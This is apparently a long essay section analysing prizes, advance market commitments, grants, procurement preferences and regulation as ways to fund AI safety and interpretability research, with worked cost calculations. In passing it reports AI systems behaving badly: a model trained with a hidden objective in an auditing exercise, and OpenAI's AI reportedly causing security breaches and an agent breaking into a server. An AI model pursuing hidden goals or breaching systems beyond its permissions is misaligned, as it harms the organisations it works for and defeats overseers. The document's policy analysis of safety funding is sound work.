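
A sponsor would need a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain in a given week. If the sponsor pays only for correct yes-or-no predictions, the company will answer "yes" and farmers won't learn how uncertain it was. The sponsor could instead deduct money in proportion to the squared error of the stated probability. An honest answer of 60 per cent has an average squared error of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), while claiming to be certain has an average of 0.40,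 so the company earns most by reporting what it believes.

An accurate forecast is useless if it arrives too late or farmers don't trust it, so the sponsor could also pay for each farmer who changes plans because of it. For example, a company might send forecasts to 10 million farmers, and a survey might find that 20 per cent of them changed their planting date, compared with 12 per cent in similar districts without the forecasts. The difference of 8 percentage points represents 800,000 farmers, so at $5 each the company would earn $4 million. The sponsor should pay this only if the forecasts also passed the accuracy test, because a bad forecast can change farmers' plans too.

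Funders have already paid for results in education. The Global Learning XPRIZE offered $15 million for software that would help children in remote villages teach themselves to read, write and do arithmetic within 15 months. Five finalists received $1 million each, and the organisers tested their software on tablets with nearly 3,000 children in Tanzania. In 2019, the two teams whose pupils had made the most progress shared the remaining $10 million.

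This measured something close to what the sponsor wanted, but it was open only to software. A contract in the Indian state of Rajasthan allowed any method. Between 2015 and 2018 a foundation promised to pay according to how many girls the charity Educate Girls enrolled in school, and how much its pupils' test scores improved compared with those in similar villages. An investor covered the costs in advance. After two years the pupils had made only about half the planned progress, so the charity changed its teaching, and they finished at 160 per cent of the target. If the contract had specified the teaching method, the charity might have had to keep using one that wasn't working.

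### Paying for the outcome instead of the use of AI

Sovereign AI's scheme reserves its budget for "novel AI solutions", which rules out cheaper solutions that don't use AI. Suppose a hospital wants fewer missed appointments and offers suppliers £10 for each one they prevent. An AI scheduling system would prevent 8,000 and cost £100,000, so its maker would lose £20,000. Simple text reminders would prevent 7,000 and cost £10,000, for a profit of £60,000. The AI system would prevent 1,000 more missed appointments, but at an extra cost of £90 each. In a contest restricted to AI, the scheduling system would win, and the hospital might never discover that text reminders were the better option.

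The Longitude Prize on ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, offers £7.5 million to teams that use AI to find targets for new drugs. Twenty teams receive £100,000 each, ten of those receive a further £200,000 each, and five of the ten receive another £500,000 each. One winner receives £1 million in 2031, so most of the money goes to teams before the final prize is awarded. A group that found an equally good target by laboratory screening alone could not win.

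By contrast, the malaria AMC designed in 2005 let companies choose how to develop a vaccine. Under such a contract, companies could use AI wherever it saved them time or money, and buy access from a frontier developer if its models were the best for the job. The developer would gain a paying customer for work on malaria without having to enter the vaccine business.

Sponsors can reasonably restrict some prizes to AI. They may want to find out what AI can do in a field, or to train researchers to use it. The outcome they want may also be too far away to pay for directly, as a cure for ALS probably is. But they are then buying progress in AI methods, and patients may benefit less than if the same money had gone to the best available research.

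A sponsor that pays for outcomes may also overpay if AI makes research cheaper. In the earlier hold-up example, development cost 60 and the sponsor needed a fund of 20. If AI cuts the development cost to 55, a fund of 10 is enough. A sponsor that had already promised 20 would pay twice what was necessary, and taking back the difference would make its future promises less believable. It could limit the overpayment by fixing the price for products delivered in the next five years and announcing from the start that an independent committee would set a new price for later ones. This would work poorly for vaccines, which often take more than five years to develop, but better for software and weather forecasts.

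## Whether the money would move frontier developers

A well-written contract won't attract a company that has something more profitable to do. For a contestant interested only in money, a prize is worth entering if

*pR*/(1 + *r*)^*T* > *C* + *A*

Here *R* is the reward, *p* the chance of winning it, *T* the number of years until the sponsor pays, and *r* the yearly discount rate, which reflects that money is worth less the later it arrives. *C* is the cost of the work, and *A* is the profit the same staff and chips would have made on other work.

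### What a $1 billion prize is worth

Suppose a contestant has a 20 per cent chance of winning $1 billion in three years and uses an annual discount rate of 15 per cent. Its expected winnings are $200 million, worth about $131.5 million today (200 divided by 1.15³).

An outside team of 40 people that costs $500,000 per person a year would spend $60 million over the three years. The prize is worth more than twice that, but it's a small sum for a frontier developer. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue for the third quarter of 2026 that works out to about $109 million a day, so the prize would be worth little more than one day of OpenAI's revenue.

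That comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI would stay out. A very large company can still take on a small, profitable project, and $131.5 million for $60 million of work would be a good return. A developer would decline because its researchers and chips can earn more elsewhere, so the argument depends mostly on *A*.

The outside team would still break even if its chance of winning were only 9 per cent, or if its investors wanted a return of 49 per cent a year. But *p* has to include the chance that the judges reject a good entry. *pulling on ai safety with money*, the contest entry that proposed billions of dollars in rewards, mentions an XPRIZE in which several teams met the objective criteria and then failed the subjective judging. If a team has a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem and thinks the judges would accept a solution only 40 per cent of the time, its chance of winning is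 8 per cent, which is too low to justify entering.

### What a developer would give up

Developers pay their staff a great deal. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts OpenAI's stock-based pay at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, stock pay alone would average more than $500,000 a year per employee if OpenAI had fewer than about 20,800 employees. For the outside team, $500,000 is the entire assumed annual cost per person.

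Computing power is a bigger obstacle. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months. That $70 billion is about $192 million a day, so the expected value of the prize would cover roughly 16 hours of these payments.

The same people could instead improve a product whose sales are growing very quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If 40 researchers accounted for 1 per cent of that increase, they would have added $54 million a quarter, and the extra revenue would total more than $131.5 million in about seven months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss, so much of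 the extra revenue would go on costs. Still, it might continue for years, whereas the sponsor pays the prize once.

Mowshowitz (2026) identifies another obstacle in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document in which Anthropic described its business to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer that believes this won't assign its best researchers to work on a prize for three years. It might assign a few if its rivals did the same, but a prize with a single winner gives it no assurance that they will.

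OpenAI and Anthropic also don't need the cash. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that the company held more than $73 billion in cash and securities earlier in the year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion.

A larger reward could change the answer. The table shows the smallest reward at which different entrants would break even, using the same three years and 15 per cent discount rate. It sets *A* at zero, so the true figures for a developer would be higher. The developer's computing bill of $700 million is 1 per cent of what Anthropic is due to spend in 12 months.

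| Entrant | Cost of the work | Chance of winning | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team, little computing | $60 million | 20% | $456 million |
| Outside team, $100 million of computing | $160 million | 20% | $1.2 billion |
| Developer, $700 million of computing | $760 million | 20% | $5.8 billion |
| Developer with a better chance | $760 million | 60% | $1.9 billion |

Donors could afford even the largest of these. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* quotes an estimate that the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth a combined $37.8 billion, based on each holding just over 1.8 per cent of the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November. At that valuation the pledges would be worth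 about $141 billion, if the founders' shares of the company hadn't shrunk. But the money for a $5.8 billion reward could instead pay for 96 outside teams for three years, so a sponsor would need a good reason to think that only a developer could do the work.

### How much developers already spend on safety

There is no reliable public figure for how much money, staff or computing power any frontier developer devotes to safety. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at about $19 billion, but does not show how much went to safety.

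How much a prize would matter depends heavily on the missing figure for OpenAI's safety spending. If OpenAI spent 1 per cent of its research budget on safety, a $1 billion prize would equal more than five years of that spending. At 10 per cent, it would equal about six months. In the first case, the prize could greatly improve a safety team's prospects, even though it's trivial for the company as a whole.

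Without a baseline, a sponsor also can't tell whether its prize has increased safety work or only paid for work the developer had already planned. The sponsor could require each entrant to confidentially give an independent auditor its safety headcount and computing use for the previous year. Some developers would refuse, which would be useful to know before offering them billions of dollars.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Companies write such documents to reassure investors, so the filing is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave. But once a developer has outside shareholders, its managers may find it harder to defend a costly project whose only reward is a 20 per cent chance of a prize.

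### What outsiders lack

The calculation so far favours outside teams and start-ups because they give up less to enter. But it uses a 20 per cent chance of an outsider winning, which is far too high for some targets.

Whether auditors find a problem in a model can depend on how much access they have. In an auditing exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, the three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer can, did not. This fits the expectation that more access helps, but one exercise with four teams can't settle how much it matters.

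If a lack of access to a developer's model cuts the outside team's chance of winning from 20 to 5 per cent, the prize is worth about $33 million to the team, well below the team's cost of $60 million. The sponsor could restore the original incentive by raising the prize to $4 billion or by persuading a developer to open its model to contestants. Access would be much cheaper for the sponsor if a developer agreed.

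A developer that wants to win the prize has an obvious reason to refuse other contestants access to its model, and may have good security reasons too. The sponsor could make equal access a condition of entry, so that no developer could compete on its own model while keeping others out. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company, so controlled access is possible, although letting in a few chosen evaluators is much easier than letting in every contestant.

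Outsiders also lack internal data. A model may behave well in every public test and then cause trouble in a company's own systems, and only the company has the records needed to work out why. Very few entrants would be able to compete for a prize on problems like this, even if anyone could enter.

Computing power is less often decisive. Amodei considers interpretability a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because many parts of it don't need huge amounts of computing power. An outsider can test a new method on a small open model at little cost. Showing that it works on the strongest models is more expensive. In the table, an extra $100 million of computing raises the reward an outside team needs from $456 million to $1.2 billion.

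The sponsor could therefore pay outsiders to develop a method on open models and pay developers a separate, smaller reward for trying it on their own models. The developer would need only a few engineers for a few months, so its *C* and *A* would both be low.

### Companies that already pay for interpretability

Some interpretability work earns money without a sponsor. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model nobody understands. Anthropic plans to use interpretability to win customers in such industries, and Amodei has told competitors who dislike that to invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic has also invested in interpretability start-ups.

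Goodfire is the best known of these. In 2025 it announced $50 million of investment, a genomics project and a partnership to use interpretability to search for new materials. According to *Goodfire vs OpenAI*, a company-comparison page, investors put in another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

OpenAI then considered paying about four times as much. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

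This partly supports the advocates. Founders and investors do enter the field when they expect to be paid, and the possibility of a $5 billion sale attracts them more than any safety prize has so far. A prize of a few hundred million dollars might also influence frontier developers indirectly, by helping a start-up build a useful tool that a developer then buys.

But it weakens the case for a sponsor to pay for the same thing. Let *B* be what a company expects to earn from a piece of research through ordinary sales. The company will go ahead without a prize if *B* is greater than *C* + *A*. In the $60 million example, ignoring *A*, an outside team that expects $80 million from customers will do the work without a prize. A team that expects $10 million will do it only if there is a prize. If the work costs $200 million and the team expects $10 million from customers, the prize isn't enough.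 The sponsor gets additional research only when expected sales fall short of the cost by less than $131.5 million.

A sponsor should look for work that customers undervalue, such as tests that expose a developer's own failures to the public, or tools that a company would rather keep from its rivals. A tool that explains a bank's lending decisions probably isn't a good candidate, and neither is one that helps a developer find out why its agent broke into a server.

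Commercial demand may also be less secure than Goodfire's valuation suggests. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each would probably want exclusive use of a tool that gave it an advantage. They also employ people who could build their own version once they had seen how it worked. This is the hold-up problem again, because a start-up could spend $60 million on a monitor and then find that its few possible buyers offered only $20 million. An AMC with a top-up for each developer that adopts the tool would protect the start-up better than a prize would, and give it a reason to refuse an exclusive sale.

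According to the contest entry, past pull funding was either below $200 million or aimed at a very large existing industry, such as vaccines. Interpretability, by contrast, has a few start-ups and some strong academic groups. Billions of dollars might create an industry, or might bid up the pay of the few people who already know how to do the work. We can't tell which from the vaccine or DARPA programmes.

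### Rewards other than cash

If a developer barely notices $1 billion, a sponsor might offer something it can't easily buy.

*Computing power* is an attractive reward for a university group but usually a poor one for a frontier developer. For example, $1 billion would cover about five days of Anthropic's planned spending on computing. Computing power would be worth more to a developer than its price only if chips were too scarce for the developer to buy, in which case a philanthropist would have trouble getting them too. Outsiders need computing power before they can win a reward, so it is more useful to them in advance, as push funding.

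*Government contracts* could be worth more to a winner than the prize itself. Scaled Composites got a $250 million deal from a private company, Virgin Galactic, after the Ansari X Prize, and a government could promise a similar contract to the winner of a safety contest. A contract of that size would transform a small verification company, but it equals a little over two days of OpenAI's revenue. A developer might care more if the government favored safer suppliers in all its purchasing, because that would affect many contracts.

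*Faster approval*, unlike most rewards, would be worth most to the largest companies. Suppose a government reviews new models before release, and a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 10 per cent. Each day's delay would then cost the company about $10.9 million, so shortening the review by 30 days would be worth about $326 million. The company could collect this reward with every release, and the sponsor would pay no cash.

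A faster review works as a reward only if the ordinary review is slow, which would give the government a reason to keep it slow. It also reduces scrutiny of a new and possibly dangerous model in exchange for a safety result that may have little to do with that model. A government could reduce this danger by moving the winner's model to the front of the queue without shortening the review. The American vouchers for faster drug review also showed that a reward can be very valuable to companies without leading to much more research.

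*Prestige* costs less and carries fewer risks. Delaney recommends interesting problems and endorsements from famous people, and suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award". Developers compete for researchers, and an award that respected scientists took seriously might help a company recruit them. One excellent researcher who would otherwise have joined a rival might be worth more to the company than a modest cash prize. But prestige takes time to build, and the alignment contests described earlier mostly failed to build it.

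### Safety staff inside the companies

A developer's employees disagree about priorities, and many of them care about safety, as the July 2026 appeal for tools to control the pace of AI research suggests. The entry condition leaves this out because it models a developer as a single decision-maker that cares only about money. A prize might help employees who care about safety win an argument with their managers.

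Suppose a safety team asks for computing time that could earn $100 million on other work. Its managers think the research is worth $20 million to the company and say no. If the team has a 20 per cent chance of winning the $1 billion prize, the project is worth about $151.5 million and the managers should agree. If the company could earn $300 million by using the same chips for its next model, the team would still not get the computing time. A prize can therefore change a company's close decisions without changing its main priorities.

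This is plausible, but there seems to be no public example of a safety team using a prize to get more staff or chips. The contests so far were too small to test it, since no manager would reassign a computing cluster for a chance at $50,000.

The money might not stay with the team either. A company could put the winnings in its general budget, or give them to the safety team and cut the team's ordinary funding by the same amount. The sponsor could require the company to spend the winnings on safety research above the audited baseline, or it could pay the researchers directly. Split among 40 people, $1 billion would be $25 million each, enough to interest even highly paid staff. But employers usually own their employees' work, so the company would have to consent, and it might worry that its best researchers would all want to join the prize team.

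At Anthropic, the people who could decide to enter may also be the people offering the prize. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares for as long as enough of them remain. If they want Anthropic to do more safety research, they can tell it to, so a prize paid from their own pledges would add little. They have more reason to aim such a prize at outside teams or rival developers, whose staff they can't direct.

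A sponsor could test the argument about internal resources fairly easily before announcing a prize. It could ask the safety teams at several developers which project they would enter and how many chips they would need, then ask their managers to promise those chips in writing if the prize went ahead. A team that can't get that promise with $1 billion on offer probably won't get the chips later.

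## Pull funding compared with grants, purchasing rules and regulation

A sponsor that can't outbid a developer's own projects can instead pay outside researchers directly. A government can also change what it buys or what the law requires.

| Tool | Who pays if the research fails | What the sponsor must know in advance | How soon work can start | Whether rivals learn the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
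| Grant | The sponsor | Which people and plans are promising | When the money arrives | Yes, if the grant requires publication |
| Prize | The contestants | How to recognise the result | When contestants find money | Often not until the contest ends |
| AMC | The supplier | What the product must do and roughly what it will cost | When the supplier finds money | They can buy the product but may not learn the method |
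| Purchasing preference | The supplier | How to rank competing products | Before the next purchase, if a product is nearly ready | Rarely |
| Legal requirement | The regulated companies and their suppliers | What standard companies can meet | When companies believe the law is coming | Rarely, unless the law requires disclosure |

### What grants can buy

Grants can pay for research when nobody can specify the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with more than £15 million, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, after new partners joined. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed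 the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

One of the 60 comes from the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Part of their work concerns what a system should remember and forget. A prize sponsor would have had to think of this topic before offering a reward for it. Reading 800 applications takes a lot of experts' time, but a prize might not have saved much of it, because judges would have had to read the finished research instead.

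OpenAI's contribution equals less than two hours of its revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The money helps outside researchers but is little evidence that OpenAI would move its own staff to safety work.

Pull funding must still cover the cost of failure. Suppose a project costs £400,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. A grant-maker spends £4 million on average for each success. A researcher who must wait three years for payment, and who discounts future money by 15 per cent a year, needs a reward of about £6.1 million to break even. The reward costs less than grants only if it screens out weak projects. If pessimistic researchers stay away and the average chance of success among the rest rises above about 15 per cent, the necessary reward falls below £4 million. For a donor whose investments also grow by 15 per cent a year, grants and rewards cost the same even without this screening.

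### When a contract is a better reward than a prize

A government can reward an inventor with cash or with the contract to build the invention. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) shows that the usual advice, to pay cash and then have the cheapest firm build the invention, is right if the buyer knows every firm's costs but usually wrong if it doesn't.

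In the paper's model, harder work by the inventor makes a valuable result more likely. The buyer can see the value of the result but not the effort behind it. Several firms, including the inventor, could then build the project, and each firm alone knows its own cost. A firm with low costs can pretend they are higher, so the buyer has to leave the winner some profit. The buyer can use that profit to reward invention by favouring the inventor.

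Suppose the inventor and one rival each have costs that are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100 million, and the buyer values the project enough to have either firm build it. Giving the inventor a $1 million advantage in the auction raises its expected profit by about $500,000 but costs the buyer about $10,000 on average. Nearly all the inventor's gain comes from the rival, and the buyer loses only when the advantage gives the contract to a slightly more expensive firm. A cash prize of the same value to the inventor would cost the buyer the full $500,000. A $10 million advantage would give the inventor about ten times the benefit of a $1 million advantage but cost the buyer about a hundred times as much, or $1 million.

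The best advantage depends on how strongly the result suggests that the inventor worked hard. Let *β* be the value to the buyer of the extra effort it gets for each dollar of profit it leaves the inventor on a result of a given value. If a firm's true cost is *θ*, the buyer should treat a rival's cost as *θ* + *G*(*θ*)/*g*(*θ*) and the inventor's as

*θ* + (1 − min{*β*, 1})*G*(*θ*)/*g*(*θ*)

Here *G*(*θ*) is the probability that a firm's cost is *θ* or less, and *g*(*θ*) is its density. The buyer chooses the firm with the lower adjusted cost if the project is worth at least that much. In the two-firm example, *G*(*θ*)/*g*(*θ*) equals *θ*, so a rival with a cost of $30 million has an adjusted cost of $60 million.

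| Value of the invention | *β* | Inventor beats the $30 million rival if its own cost is below | Cash prize as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5 | $24 million | No |
| High | 0.5 | $40 million | No |
| Very high | Above 1 | $60 million | Yes |

The buyer penalises an inventor for a poor result, which suggests little effort. It adds cash only when a dollar of reward brings more than a dollar's worth of extra effort. If several inventors compete, it should give all the cash to one of them. Che and colleagues find that when an invention's value can't be written into a contract, the buyer should still favour the inventor if the project goes ahead, but should never penalise them. Chile and South Korea already give extra points to firms that bid to build projects they proposed.

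A secure device for checking data centres fits this approach fairly well. A government could give the designer of the best prototype an advantage in bidding for the contract to make 10,000 devices. A discovery about how AI models represent their goals fits badly, because there may be nothing to manufacture. If several firms could apply the discovery at much the same cost, competition would also leave too little profit to reward the discoverer. A cash prize would work better in such cases. A contract is also a poor reward for a university group that can't manufacture, unless it can find a partner.

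### Whether the sponsor will pay

These rewards work only if the money exists when somebody earns it. On 23 September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which had also promised the money for the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. For example, it estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if anyone built human-level AI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it, with catastrophic results. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate below 7 per cent or above 35 per cent, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent.

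FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that the fund's staff resigned and expected many promised grants to go unpaid. Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that the winners were very unlikely to receive any money. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with a total of $225,000 for six entries, 15 per cent of the Future Fund's largest single prize. It accepted work posted after 23 September 2022, so people who had started early could still enter. But it used different judges and did not take on the Future Fund's promises.

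Entrants would have had few rights even if FTX had survived. The Future Fund's decisions were final, and the rules excluded liability for damages. A panel of skilled forecasters, chosen by an outside company, could recommend entrants whom the fund had overlooked. But if the panel thought an entrant deserved a prize of $500,000 or more, the fund had to pay only $200,000. The fund promised to award at least $195,000 in total.

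The collapse of FTX also hurt people who had been promised or paid grants. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, describes Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge doctoral student who was still waiting for a $158,000 grant and had to leave the course. Some people who had already been paid worried about having to return the money, because American bankruptcy law can allow creditors to recover payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing.

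A grant holder needs the sponsor to survive mainly until the money arrives, whereas a contestant needs it to survive for the whole contest. If a sponsor has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year, a researcher who waits three months for a grant has less than a 1 per cent chance of losing it. For a company that needs ten years to develop a product, the chance that the sponsor fails before it finishes is about 26 per cent.

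### Escrow, binding contracts and independent judges

Sponsors can reduce this risk by putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until somebody earns it. But escrow might not have protected the Future Fund's prizes. Even if the fund had set the money aside on the day it announced them, the transfer would have fallen within the 90-day period, and FTX's creditors might have tried to recover it. Money from several unconnected donors would have been safer.

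The pneumococcal AMC used the World Bank as an intermediary. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* explains that the bank holds donors' payments as designated assets and passes them on under the AMC's terms. Some donors paid on a schedule and others as demand arose, so suppliers also had to trust the donors to keep paying. Italy and Britain had promised about three-quarters of the $1.5 billion.

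A binding contract limits the sponsor's power to change the terms. The pneumococcal AMC had a written offer to suppliers, a charter for its independent committee and detailed procedures, all dating from June 2009. Gavi and the World Bank amended them through a formal agreement, the *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011). By contrast, the Future Fund could change its rules as it liked for the first two weeks.

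Independent judges matter most when an award could hurt the sponsor. If AI company employees endow a prize, as Delaney suggests, the best entry might expose a serious flaw in their own company's model. The award could lower the value of their shares, so they shouldn't be able to replace the judges or stop the payment.

Delaney also wants a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy to hold the money in escrow. This could remove much of the financial advantage Delaney sees in paying later. A donor whose AI shares grow by 20 per cent a year needs about $402 million today to pay a $1 billion prize in five years. If the escrow account holds bonds that earn 4 per cent a year, the donor needs $822 million. The donor could put the shares in escrow instead, but the prize would then shrink if the shares lost value.

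Governments and companies may also lose interest, as Microsoft's pause in buying carbon removal showed. A new government can usually abandon an announced plan more easily than a signed contract, so suppliers should value a contract more. Under IFP's plan for verification prizes, philanthropists would provide the prize money and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would judge the contests. IFP thinks the centre needs at least $84 million a year for all its work. If Congress cut the centre's budget, the prize money would be unaffected, but the contests might lose their judges. The rules could name a replacement judge in advance.

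### Purchasing rules

A government can also reward safety through its existing purchases. FAS proposes that US agencies prefer interpretable AI systems, especially for high-stakes work, by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. For example, suppose an opaque system is offered for $10 million and a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds a $2 million risk charge to the opaque system when comparing the offers, the interpretable one wins. The government needs no separate fund, although it pays $1 million more.

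Deciding which system deserves the charge is difficult, and FAS admits that ranking systems by interpretability is "currently challenging". It suggests that companies could disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but doubts that this would be enough for a ranking. A company can do excellent interpretability research and still sell a model that nobody understands very well, so ranking companies by their efforts could mislead buyers. The strongest models may also be about equally opaque. If every bidder received the same $2 million charge, the preference would not affect the choice between them.

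A narrower test would be easier to defend. A government team could plant a harmful behaviour in a copy of each bidder's model and give extra points to those whose tools found it. This would reward one useful ability without requiring an overall measure of interpretability, but bidders would have to let the government alter copies of their models.

### Regulation as a source of demand

A binding requirement can create a market without any fund. Suppose a law requires every frontier model to have an independently tested monitor, and five developers would each have to spend $60 million to build one. A specialist company could build a monitor for $60 million and sell it to each developer for $20 million, taking in $100 million and saving each developer $40 million. Unlike an AMC, the law would create demand for as long as it remained in force.

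The US Clean Air Act of 1970 worked similarly. It required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent, which existing technology could not do. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars for the 1975 model year, although regulators had already postponed the full standards. A law that required a monitor nobody could build would likewise force a government either to block new models or to relax the rule.

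An ordinary minimum standard also gives companies no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a competition. A regulator would reject every model below a minimum score, pair the remaining models at random, and give the company with the higher-scoring model in each pair a reward such as a tax credit. This is an all-pay auction, because companies that lose can't recover what they spent on compliance.

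Let *p* be the cost of meeting the minimum, *v* the value of the extra reward to a company, and *F*(*z*) the share of competitors that value it at *z* or less. The company's best spending is

*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*)d*z*

If the values companies place on the reward are spread evenly between zero and $20 million, a company that values it at $10 million spends $2.5 million more than the minimum, and one that values it at $20 million spends $10 million more.

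In simulations, the auction increased spending on compliance by up to about 20 per cent and participation by up to about 15 per cent compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures come from assumed valuations, not from observations of AI companies. Higher participation means companies submit models they would otherwise have kept off the market, which isn't necessarily good for safety.

The proposal assumes that a single compliance score rises whenever a company spends more on compliance. Bornstein and colleagues tested this assumption on image classifiers. Raising the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 per cent reduced the average unfairness score from 22.55 to 9.38. Fairness in a small classifier has an accepted measure and a known remedy, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a frontier model has dangerous hidden goals. If a company can game the score,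 the auction will lead it to spend more on gaming it. The auction also discourages sharing, because a company that helps a rival improve its score is more likely to lose the reward.

### Combining the tools

Some of the weaknesses of one tool can be offset by another.

| Problem | Combination | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams can't afford to wait for payment | A grant for part of the cost and a reward on delivery | The sponsor may choose the wrong teams for grants |
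| Nobody can define the result | Grants to develop a test, then a prize for passing it | The test may miss the real danger |
| Teams keep useful findings secret | Smaller prizes for published findings alongside the main prize | Teams may still withhold their best ideas |
| The inventor can't manufacture cheaply | A cash prize for the design, then open bidding for production | The manufacturer may still need the inventor's help |
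| The sponsor may disappear | Several donors, escrow and a binding contract | Money in escrow may earn much less |
| Purchases end when the fund is empty | An AMC for early purchases and a law that requires later ones | Legislators may never pass the law |

IFP's programme for compute verification combines several of these policy tools. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund research, shared test sites would make it cheaper to enter the field, and prizes would reward results. A new consortium would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which could give successful verification tools their first customer.

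Combining an AMC with a law could solve a timing problem. Legislators may not want to require a monitor that doesn't exist, and companies may not want to build one before anybody has to buy it. A sponsor could promise to subsidise the first monitors that pass a test, and legislators could pass a law that takes effect a year after an independent committee confirms that at least two suppliers sell a monitor that meets the standard. Requiring two suppliers would keep either from charging developers whatever it liked. A developer might try to delay the law by buying one of the suppliers, so the committee should count only companies that no developer controls. The AMC should also require suppliers to keep selling to everyone if their ownership changes.
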